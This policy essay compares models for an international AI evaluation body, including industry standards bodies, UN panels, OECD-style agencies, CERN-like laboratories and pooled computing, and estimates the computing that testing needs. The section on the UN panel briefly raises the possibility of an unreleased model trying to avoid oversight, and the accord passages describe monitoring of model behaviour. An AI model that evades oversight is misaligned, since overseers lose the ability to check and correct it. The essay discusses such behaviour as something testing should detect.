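Hassabis wants the tests updated perhaps every quarter. The body would at first develop them in consultation with the companies, and later build its own hidden tests. It would do better to start with some hidden tests, since a company that helped write a test knows what to train for. Hassabis does not say who would decide when the process was ready to become compulsory. If the companies held many seats on the board that decided, they could postpone the change.

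Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Axios in an interview that he wanted the body to begin work before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He envisaged a board with a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Industry, government and open-source developers would also have seats. The body would answer to the US government.

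The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the idea within a day, and Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point, according to the South African news site TechCentral. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. There was less disagreement about American leadership. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach, and OpenAI has asked Washington to lead a push for global standards.

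### The Standards Authority and the White House accord

By September the companies were planning a body without the government. OpenAI announced on 15 September that it was working with other leading developers on common standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or in early 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

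Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same reporting, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before it became more involved.

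According to 李, the Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do all the testing frontier models need, but they had not agreed how the Authority and CAISI would divide the work.

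They also had not settled the membership. They did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the Authority would become a barrier to new competitors. The three companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group they founded with Microsoft in 2023, so the Authority needs to do more than give them another place to meet.

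The Authority would resemble FINRA less than the body in Hassabis's plan would. A brokerage firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business with the public. Unless a government or large customers required membership, an AI company could leave the Authority and keep selling its models. The Authority would also have no equivalent of the SEC to reject weak rules.

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company that develops frontier models should:

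- monitor their abilities and behaviour during training and deployment
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works
- hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check it again
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means voluntary. It has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump suggested a committee of about ten people would oversee the enterprise. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating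 ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalising self-regulation and notes that Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

Meta and Nvidia signed this accord after their chief executives opposed a new public-private regulator. The accord probably attracted more companies because it required less of them.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed with officials on 3 December to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim to hold the first board committee meetings by then. The auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled what they should check, and before the Standards Authority can certify them. Companies that choose their own auditors in December may be reluctant to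 replace them later.

None of this gives a foreign government the right to see the audits. But if the companies and their auditors adopted a common report format, an international evaluator could ask for the reports in its access contracts. It would then have a record of each company's controls to compare with its own test results.

### The arguments for and against an industry body

The founders of a private body do not have to wait for parliaments. They also start with the people who know the models best and with companies that can grant access to those models, which would avoid months of separate negotiations. Founding a body can still take longer than its supporters hope, as the slip from Hassabis's target of late 2026 to a possible launch in 2027 suggests.

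A stronger argument is that the companies could easily share the cost, whereas few governments would spend $100 million a year on testing other countries' models. That budget would be ten times CAISI's reported $10 million, but only about 0.3% of the $30 billion that, according to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking from investors in September. Hassabis argues that substantial funding, mostly from industry, is needed to hire excellent researchers and run large-scale tests.

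The same money creates a risk of capture, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to supervise it. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, thezvi agrees with the policy analyst Peter Wildeford that a FINRA for AI would be especially vulnerable to capture and would still need a government body above it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues feared that their consortium could become a lobbying group, or that companies might join mainly to influence the tests. They also warned that an organisation that depends on one large member can fail when that member leaves. With only three founding companies, the Standards Authority could face this problem from the start.

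Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by thezvi, objects that Hassabis proposes to measure whether models are dangerous without a plan for what to do if they are. Other critics quoted there point out that the review might miss models that a company uses only internally. That problem would be easier to fix, since the body could require members to submit a model when they start using it widely inside the company, though it would need some way to discover a company that did not comply.

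The main objection for other countries is American control. TechCentral notes that nothing in Hassabis's framework gives South Africa or any other African government a voice in deciding which models reach its market. Washington would also keep its power to cut off access, which it used on two Anthropic models in June. A published test would make another cutoff less likely, because officials would already know what the model could do, but they could still ignore the test.

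Hassabis also does not explain how an American body would persuade Chinese developers to submit their models. A compulsory review could stop American companies from offering an untested Chinese model as a service, but people elsewhere could still download it. The body could at least test an open-weight model after its release without anyone's permission.

A private, voluntary body can also put pressure on developers if others attach consequences to its findings. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, as saying that international standards for banks and against money laundering worked because ignoring them carried real penalties. For AI, a government could refuse to buy a model that the body had not recently evaluated, or an insurer could charge its developer more.

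### How drug regulators and companies came to share an association

The International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use (ICH) brings regulators and industry together more closely than the Standards Authority would. A drug regulator and an industry association from each of Europe, Japan and the United States started it as a conference in 1990. Companies had been repeating similar tests because each market had its own requirements.

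The conference had no treaty and at first no legal personality. An international federation of drug manufacturers provided its secretariat. Groups of experts from the regulators and the industry drafted guidelines on how companies should test a medicine's quality, safety and effectiveness. They also agreed on a common structure for the documents a company submits when it applies to sell a new medicine.

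In October 2015 the founders turned the conference into an association under Swiss law. This was legally simple because a non-commercial association gains legal personality in Switzerland when it adopts written statutes that set out its purpose, resources and organisation and show that it intends to exist as a corporate body. The reform gave ICH its own assembly and made it easier for other regulators to join. China's regulator joined in 2017.

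Companies contribute their knowledge throughout the writing of a guideline, but they do not adopt the final text. Experts from regulators and industry first agree on a technical document. The regulators turn it into a draft guideline and consult the public in their own countries. The regulatory members then adopt the final version, and each puts it into effect under its own law.

An AI body could copy this division. Developers would help design a test and explain how it might go wrong, and national institutes would decide whether to adopt it. ICH could operate without legal personality for 25 years, since it only wrote guidelines. A body that tests models could not wait that long, because it would need its own contracts, computers and insurance from the start.

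An international AI body may not succeed as ICH did, for two reasons. The regulators who founded ICH could already block the sale of a medicine, so companies had a strong reason to help agree on one set of tests, and a guideline gained force when regulators used it. Most national institutes that test AI have no such power. ICH also began with established methods that differed between countries, whereas AI evaluators are still inventing many of theirs.

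Companies, not ICH, test medicines, and regulators examine the results. ICH is therefore a stronger precedent for a private body that writes methods with industry than for one that judges the industry's products. A body that does the testing would need a stricter separation between its funders and its decision-makers. A private body can also be a temporary step, as was the British company that preceded the treaty organisation for the SKA radio telescope.

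### Choices for the founders of a private body

Who sits on the board matters most when a test result embarrasses a member. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested that members without a conflict of interest could make decisions and write standards, while those with a conflict would have a more passive role. They also mentioned CERN, where funders decide budgets and broad aims but researchers have substantial control over daily work. In an AI evaluation body, developers could comment on methods and costs without voting on test results or on which models to test.

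Hassabis's majority of independent directors would help little if AI companies appointed them all. To keep them independent, the statutes should state who appoints them, how long they serve and whether they may own shares in AI companies. National institutes or scientific academies could make some of the appointments. For an international body, a limit on the number of directors from any one country would also matter, since most of the companies likely to pay for it are American.

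The body could be funded by fees for each evaluation, annual dues, government money or a mixture. Fees rise with the workload but give the evaluator a reason to please frequent customers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues worried that governments could also influence decisions by threatening to cut their contributions. It would be safer for companies to pay several years' dues in advance into a common fund, with no refund if they left. A company could still refuse to renew, but it could not punish the body immediately for a bad report.

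Staff independence is expensive because evaluators can often earn more from developers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubted that a consortium could match those salaries. The body could borrow experts from companies for a limited time, but they should not assess their employer's models or those of its closest competitors. Permanent staff would need to sell or freeze any shares in developers, and wait some months before joining a company whose model they had tested. Very strict rules could leave the body without enough experts, so the rules should be stricter for people who run and grade the tests than for those who only advise on methods.

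The founders must also decide what the body will publish. Hassabis would encourage companies to publish technical details of their models, but he does not say whether the standards body would publish its own findings. If it published only a list of models that passed, outsiders could not tell a narrow pass from an easy one, and a foreign institute could not reuse the result. The statutes should require a report on every completed evaluation, including evaluations of models that companies decide not to release. Otherwise, a company could withdraw after a poor result and leave no public record of it. The statutes could let the body delay or restrict publication of the most dangerous details.

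### Programmes that existing organisations have created

Founders who want governments in charge can start a programme inside an existing organisation. Two UN organisations, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme, founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) this way in 1988, and no state had to ratify a treaty. In 1987 the governing bodies of both organisations had supported creating a mechanism for governments to assess climate science. The panel first met in November 1988, the UN General Assembly endorsed it that December, and it completed its first assessment in 1990.

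The IPCC has kept its permanent staff small. The WMO hosts its secretariat in Geneva, and governments contribute voluntarily to a trust fund. Scientists write the assessments without pay from the panel and review only existing research. Member governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They cannot easily dismiss a text they have accepted, but the process takes time and lets each government object to the wording.

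Gruetzemacher and colleagues considered a similar commission for AI evaluation as a lightweight alternative to their consortium, but thought that preventing extreme risks would probably require more than expert advice. An assessment every few years would also be a poor guide to models that developers replace several times a year. A commission without its own testers could summarise only the results that companies and national institutes had chosen to share.

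The International Energy Agency (IEA) shows that a programme can have more independence and stronger duties. After the 1973 oil crisis, the United States and other oil-importing countries wanted to prepare together for future shortages. The OECD Council created the IEA by a decision on 15 November 1974, as an autonomous agency within the organisation. The IEA has its own governing board and executive director, but it uses the OECD's legal framework.

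The OECD's voting rules made it possible to found the International Energy Agency even though some members did not want to take part. The OECD's council normally acts by mutual agreement, so any member can block a decision by voting against it. If a member abstains, the decision binds the others but not that member. France abstained and joined the agency only in 1992. A group of OECD members could set up an AI agency in the same way if the United States and every other reluctant member were willing to abstain.

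The council's decision created the IEA quickly, but its members' binding duties came from a treaty. Sixteen states signed the treaty three days after the decision, committing themselves to keep emergency oil stocks and share supplies in a crisis. They applied it provisionally at once, and it entered into force in January 1976. An AI agency could likewise begin testing models under a council decision, but a duty to secure access to developers' models would probably need a treaty or new national laws.

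The OECD is a practical host for a small group of governments. It has economists, statisticians and staff who work on AI policy, and most of the Network's members already belong to it. Singapore and Kenya do not, and the EU takes part without being a full member. China is not a member either. The agency could admit them only through special arrangements.

### The UN panel, the Dialogue and the International AI Safety Report

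The United Nations offers almost universal membership. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with seats for 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends the experts and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or institutional affiliation. The panel covers the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI.

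In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's first members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The vote shows that a UN body can start without American support. But a UN testing programme would be much harder to run without that support than a scientific panel, because American companies own many of the models it would need to test.

The panel reviews existing research and produces an annual report that is relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. It can also write shorter briefs on particular subjects, such as the one it published in September 2026 on loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. A brief can help governments judge the evidence, but it can't establish whether a particular unreleased model tries to avoid oversight, because that requires direct access to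 the model and people to test it.

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss international cooperation. It scheduled the first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue. Countries without an AI institute can ask questions there, but the Dialogue has no testing staff and cannot require a developer to take part.

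The International AI Safety Report began outside the UN. Governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 agreed to support a scientific review of advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Around 100 experts contributed to each full report, with advisers nominated by about 30 countries and by the UN, the EU and the OECD. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

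This arrangement was fast because Britain supplied the staff and money and the writers kept control of the text. Governments' advisers can comment, but governments don't approve the text line by line as they do at the IPCC. The weaknesses are that the work relies heavily on one host government and that no separate legal body exists to sign an access contract or hold private tests.

The panel, the Dialogue and the Safety Report's writers do not test models. An international evaluator could give the panel and the writers better evidence without replacing either.

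Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues argued for two separate assessments in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The UN would lead a broad assessment involving many governments, and an independent group would write a narrower annual report on the risks of advanced AI. They considered the network of AI institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council (a federation of scientific bodies) as possible hosts for the annual report.

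They argue that political legitimacy and speed are hard to combine. A process open to every government can persuade more of them to accept its findings, but it also gives them more opportunities to delay or weaken the text. A small independent group can work faster, though countries with no part in it may doubt the result. The panel and the Safety Report now roughly match this division. Having both duplicates some work, but comparing two assessments can also reveal mistakes in either, as long as they do not rely on the same few experts and the same published tests.

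The United Nations University, the UN's academic arm, has published an argument for limiting the UN's role further, so that it builds norms and leaves technical regulation to others. There is a good practical case for this division. A UN meeting could agree that states should warn one another about a dangerous capability, while specialists elsewhere decide how to measure it. But norms eventually depend on measurement, and if a few countries control all the tests, the rest will have agreed to a rule they cannot check for themselves.

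As a modest compromise, the UN panel could nominate some questions for testing, and national institutes or a private evaluator could run the tests. The panel could ask several institutes to investigate the same question independently, then publish where they agreed. This would give countries outside the Network some influence over what evaluators measure, without requiring the UN to build a laboratory or guard secret tests.

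### Choices for a programme inside a larger organisation

A programme gets many of its rules from its host, so its founders need to settle these points in the decision that creates it:

- **Board seats.** The IEA has a board of participating governments, separate from the OECD Council. An AI programme could use the same arrangement so that countries outside the work did not control it. It should also have a scientific committee with authority over methods, because government representatives are unlikely to have the expertise to settle a dispute about a test.
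- **Funding.** Money from the host's general budget is steadier than voluntary contributions, but every member then has a say in whether to cut it. A separate trust fund can start with a few willing governments, as long as no donor can choose which company's models the programme tests. If companies contribute computing credits, the programme needs enough money to buy computing elsewhere when one of them withdraws.
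- **Staff independence.** UN staff may not take instructions from governments, which is a useful protection. Recruitment rules and pay scales may make it hard to hire specialists quickly, however. National institutes could lend testers, but the programme's director should assign their work and keep them away from models made in their own country when the result is politically sensitive.
- **Publication.** Line-by-line approval by governments would be a serious mistake for test results, since the country where a developer is based could block an unwelcome finding. Governments could attach comments, as states do after chemical weapons inspections, but the programme's scientists should have the final say.

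The founding decision should also specify who can sign contracts for the programme and whether the host accepts liability for leaks. A host that refused liability could still publish written assessments, but few developers would let it test an unreleased model.

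## Building a shared laboratory or computing facility

An evaluator inside an existing organisation could borrow computers from that organisation's members. Many scientists and politicians would like a body with its own staff and computers, which they often call a "CERN for AI" after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member governments jointly fund accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. But people use the phrase for very different projects, some of which would not evaluate anyone else's models.

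### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts the overlapping and competing descriptions of such an organisation into five concepts. It proposes assessing the value of each with Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool for analysing the power of an organisation's suppliers and customers, its existing rivals, possible newcomers, and the substitutes available to customers.

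By this analysis, an evaluation laboratory's main weakness would be its dependence on suppliers, because a few developers own the models and a few companies make the chips. Governments with a good national institute can also do much of the work without it, and AI companies compete for the same staff. The laboratory would be most valuable where governments lack a good alternative, such as in testing a Chinese model for American allies and an American model for China, if both sides trusted it.

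The most ambitious version of a shared laboratory would build frontier models itself. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* suggests merging frontier AI efforts into a single secure and transparent project. Such a project would have to evaluate its own models, but if the merger succeeded, few other frontier developers would be left to test.

The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* describes a European laboratory whose core mission is to make AI trustworthy. The laboratory would pursue several lines of research at once and spend €30–35 billion on computing over three years. Its research could produce better tests, but its purpose would not be to evaluate other developers' products.

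Of the proposals for a shared laboratory, Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research* comes closest to an international evaluator. It calls for a body to research the risks of advanced AI. Regulators would act on its findings and then fund research into whatever remained unresolved. Frazier concludes that an international body would do this research better than a national or local one. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues described in 2023 was similar, and its research included the science of evaluation.

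Some planned facilities would supply computing power but not evaluate AI. The EU's proposed "gigafactories", for example, are large data centres that would rent out machine time, and an evaluator could be a customer.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* opposes starting with any of these and argues that political agreement should come first, as it did with the ozone layer. The argument is strong when the goal is to limit AI development, since a laboratory can't make anyone accept a limit. It is weaker when the goal is to evaluate AI, because governments can agree to measure something before they agree on what to do about the result.

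### How scientists and governments founded CERN, EMBL and the SKA telescope

Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look* traces CERN to 1949, when the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a multinational laboratory at a conference in Lausanne. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, to adopt a resolution in favour of regional research laboratories. The resolution did not commit any government to a machine, a site or a budget.

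In February 1952 eleven states signed an agreement that created a provisional council. The council set up groups to design two accelerators and plan the laboratory, and in October it chose Geneva over sites in Denmark, the Netherlands and France. Some residents opposed a nuclear laboratory, but its supporters won a cantonal referendum in June 1953 by more than two to one.

Twelve states agreed on CERN's permanent convention in July 1953. It set out CERN's purpose, governing council and financial rules. It also barred military work and required CERN to make its results public, which an AI evaluator could not promise to do for every result. Seven states, including Switzerland as the host, had to ratify the convention before it took effect, and together they had to pay at least 75% of the budget. It entered into force on 29 September 1954, four months after workers started digging at the site.

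CERN's founders could settle the design of the main accelerator later than its site. In 1952 the designers visited Brookhaven, an American laboratory, and learned of a new way to focus the beam. They dropped their plan for a larger copy of an existing machine and designed a much more powerful one. The convention required only an energy above 10 gigaelectronvolts, and the finished machine reached 24 in 1959. A treaty for an AI laboratory could likewise specify what its computers must do and leave the choice of chips until later.

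CERN Courier's *New CERNs for a fractured world* points out that CERN's founders were mostly Western Europeans who shared a discipline, and that they included Nobel laureates who could enlist sympathetic diplomats. AI evaluators are less united, and many leading experts work for companies whose AI the laboratory would test.

Chatham House notes that CERN also inspired new institutions in molecular biology and astronomy. The biologists started with an association of scientists, the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), which they registered under Swiss law in 1964. The Volkswagen Foundation paid for its early work. EMBO offered fellowships and courses, which needed neither a treaty nor a building. It also kept planning a central laboratory, although some biologists doubted that their field needed one, since most of its equipment cost far less than an accelerator.

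Governments took over the funding in stages. In 1969 they signed an agreement creating the European Molecular Biology Conference, an intergovernmental body that paid for the fellowships and courses. The agreement also allowed special projects, so states that wanted a laboratory could build one without the others. Those states signed a separate treaty in 1973, which created the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) when it entered into force in July 1974.

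EMBL put its headquarters in Heidelberg but placed outstations in Hamburg and Grenoble, next to powerful X-ray and neutron sources that other organisations had already paid for. Biologists could use these expensive machines without EMBL having to build them.

Astronomers took longer to reach a treaty for the Square Kilometre Array (SKA), a radio telescope with antennas in South Africa and Australia. In 1997 institutes in six countries agreed to study the technology together, and in 2000 a wider group signed a memorandum creating a steering committee. These agreements let the institutes compare designs before any government promised to pay for construction.

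By 2011 the project needed a body that could employ staff and manage the design work, so its members founded a non-profit company in Britain. In 2012 the company's members decided to split the telescope between the two candidate sites. Seven countries signed a treaty in March 2019. It required five ratifications, including those of Australia, South Africa and Britain, which hosts the headquarters. The treaty entered into force in January 2021, and construction began that July.

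The founders of an AI laboratory could postpone much the same things: the permanent site, the largest machines and the treaty. They would need security rules and the capacity to sign contracts from the start, because developers would want both before handing over an unreleased model. They would also lose more by waiting, because a model may be obsolete before a new laboratory can test it, whereas the particles and galaxies that earlier facilities studied were still there when the instruments were ready.

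### How much computing an evaluator needs

A laboratory that only evaluates models needs far fewer chips than one that trains them. To process one token, a language model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. "Active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token. Training takes about three times as much work per token, since the computer must also work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter. With N active parameters and D tokens, the approximate totals are:

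Testing: 2ND operations

Training: 6ND operations

Suppose a developer trains a hypothetical model with 200 billion (2 × 10¹¹) active parameters on 30 trillion (3 × 10¹³) tokens, and an evaluator then tests it on 100 billion (10¹¹) tokens.

Testing: 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹¹ = 4 × 10²² operations

Training: 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

Training takes 900 times as many operations as testing, mostly because it uses 300 times as many tokens. A test programme of 100 billion tokens is generous. It is enough for 40,000 attempts at the 2.5-million-token limit that the British institute sets for its shorter cyber tasks.

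The gap in chip time is smaller, because testing uses chips less efficiently. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If testing achieves 10% of that and training 40%, the test programme would occupy 500 chips for about nine days and the training run 10,000 chips for about 104 days. Training would then use 225 times as much chip time.

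This estimate leaves out several costs. An agent that works for hours has to keep track of a long history, which takes extra computation. The evaluator must also run the simulated networks that the agent attacks, and often a second AI model to grade the answers. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, so a thousand runs at that price would cost $168,000.

Even if the facility runs few tests, it needs enough memory to hold the models it evaluates. The parameters of a 2-trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, would fill the memory of 25 H100s, and running the model would take more. Secure hosting also requires guarded rooms, isolated networks and people to monitor them.

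Staff would probably cost more than the chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the test programme above would cost about $330,000. A hundred employees at an average of $200,000 each would cost $20 million a year, enough for 60 such programmes.

But tests are getting longer. If tokens per test doubled every 4.7 months, as the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete does, the programme would need about 34 times as many tokens after two years. The 900-fold difference between training and testing would then shrink to about 26-fold, unless training grew too. An evaluator should be able to expand its computing quickly, but it does not need to start with a machine built for training.

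### Plans to pool computing power

The best-developed plan for a shared laboratory is for building models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is addressed to "bridge powers", its term for countries that have AI researchers, data and computers but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. According to the paper, the US has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues argue that countries that import American or Chinese AI risk losing access to it, while those that avoid it risk falling behind.

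Abecassis and colleagues propose pooling computers, researchers and data. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and they hope a well-funded project could attract many of these 87. But some of the 87 already have good jobs in Silicon Valley, and many of those might stay there.

The partnership would have a few core sites rather than one per member, so that each site has enough talented people. Members could contribute money, computing, data or staff, and receive rights to the models in return. Appointed managers would run the work under government oversight, with enough freedom to avoid long negotiations over each decision. These arrangements could also suit an evaluator.

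In the Blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They extended past growth rates and warn readers to treat the results with caution. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates a much higher cost, about $500 billion over four years for the whole project, including roughly 3 million modern chips. He offers it as a plan for countries that are serious about catching up, and as a reason for others to give up the idea.

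*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* summarises the Blueprint and explains its proposal to pool money for training. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, while the cost of running it rises with use. The paper therefore suggests that countries share the cost of training and run the finished models themselves.

By this reasoning, sharing tests saves more than sharing computing. A good test, like a book, has to be written only once, while running it is closer to printing, which adds a cost for every copy. Another institute could use Zero Energy, for example, without repeating the five months of work behind it. The best economic case for a shared evaluation laboratory is that it could spread the cost of its tests, and of the people who write them, over many countries.

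In *AI Multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan propose starting smaller, with a 36-month path for a few middle powers and public-interest organisations to build and govern shared infrastructure, including computing, data, models and evaluation. The first pilots would be in green energy trade, putting a value on nature, and biosecurity monitoring. Evaluation is only part of the plan, and these pilots would mainly show whether the partners could build useful applications together.

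Their earlier article in the Taipei Times (2025) describes how computing centres and companies in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia pooled capacity to offer Apertus, an open Swiss language model, to the public. An evaluation network could use a similar arrangement to run the same tests on the same open model at every site and quickly find out whether the results matched.

Taylor and Tan would start with problems where good data and technology already exist, where each participant gains enough from cooperation to justify the effort, and where voters can see the benefit. Testing open-weight models meets the first two conditions fairly well. The third is harder to meet because the public may never hear about an accident that an evaluation prevented.

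A related plan, *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), would combine national laboratories and companies into a commercial developer. It recommends starting with four laboratories instead of twenty and letting members specialise, some possibly in evaluation. Starting with four also makes sense for an evaluator. But a member that evaluates models for the group that sells them would be doing quality control, and outsiders would still need an independent evaluator.

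### The EU's gigafactories in late 2026

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers, invited bids on 30 July 2026 for up to seven AI gigafactories. This is the largest public attempt to share computing in Europe, and EuroHPC JU has not yet chosen the builders. Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) measure the gigafactories' size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, so that bidders can offer newer chips.

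| | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimum chips, first phase** | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| **Minimum chips, second phase** | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| **EU money per site, first phase** | €100 million | €200 million |
| **Further EU money per site** | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

Private consortia would build, own and run the sites. EuroHPC JU expects each site to cost at least €4–5 billion. The EU and national governments would be early customers, promising to buy computing time over several years. The EU's payments cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating states must at least match them. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that the only firm EU money is roughly €1 billion for the first phase. The rest depends on an EU budget that governments have not yet agreed.

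The original deadline for bids was 12 November. In October, after receiving no bids, EuroHPC moved it to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). In early November it extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures. The deadline for large sites stayed at 3 December, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). However, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports a later extension to 30 December.

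Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, called the November delay very unfortunate but said member states had asked for it, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). She said the Commission had expected four or five interested groups and received 77 proposals. Some of that interest has since faded. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that industry experts doubt whether enough European companies want to rent computers to train their own models.

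Abecassis and colleagues had counted on five AI gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. The Commission still plans to choose the winning bidders in early 2027, and EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) gives them 18 months to begin operations. Abecassis and colleagues had also expected the French supercomputer Alice Recoque in 2026, but EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) gives the date as 2027.

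An evaluator should not wait for the gigafactories, and would need only a small fraction of one's capacity. On the assumptions used earlier, 75,000 H100s could finish the 100-billion-token test programme in about an hour and a half.

### Where to put the machines and who should own them

Distance between sites matters less for evaluation than for training. Training works best when thousands of chips in one place exchange data constantly, but an evaluator can send separate test questions to separate sites. A consortium led by the telecoms company Telia wants to spread an AI gigafactory over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. EuroHPC's rules require at least one site in such a project to have 75,000 chips, but an evaluator would have no reason to copy that rule.

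The law at each site matters more, because a government that can stop people, chips or model weights from crossing its border can stop the tests. Like EMBL with its outstations, the laboratory could have a headquarters in a country that most members trust and small secure rooms near the main developers or the data centres that host their models. The host countries would have to promise visas for foreign staff and protection for records before the laboratory signed a lease.

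A laboratory could own its computers, rent them, or accept machine time from its members. Owning gives it the most control but ties up money in equipment that becomes outdated quickly. Renting is faster and avoids a long argument over which country hosts the facility. Contributed time is cheap, but a member could withdraw it after a finding it dislikes.

The laboratory would do best to own a few hundred chips for its most sensitive work, rent the rest from at least two suppliers, and use members' computers for research on open models. If a private company starts the laboratory before a treaty organisation takes over, as happened with the Square Kilometre Array, the company's first contracts should allow it to transfer the equipment and leases to that organisation.

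### Sharing machine time and buying equipment

At CERN and most large telescopes, scientists propose experiments and expert committees recommend which to accept. This works well for research, but a developer may give evaluators an unreleased model for only a week, which is too short for a committee that meets twice a year.

The laboratory could reserve perhaps half its time for urgent tests and let researchers use any of that time that would otherwise be idle. National institutes could compete for most of the remaining time, with a smaller share set aside for countries that have no institute. The director would decide when an urgent test could interrupt other work and would publish the reason afterwards. Without published reasons, members might suspect that the laboratory always interrupted the same countries' projects.

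Buyers of machine time also need to check how firmly it is guaranteed. EuroHPC JU wants gigafactories to provide a single block of computing capacity for exceptionally heavy public workloads, but only on a "best-efforts basis". An evaluator with a 20-day testing window should pay for a firm reservation or keep a second supplier ready.

EuroHPC's purchasing method is a more useful model for an international evaluator than its timetable. EuroHPC acts for 18 participating states under a joint agreement. A framework contract with each winning consortium will set the general terms, and later contracts will cover specific amounts of machine time. States that do not host a gigafactory can buy time under the same terms. An international evaluator could sign similar framework contracts with existing cloud companies and place its first order within weeks.

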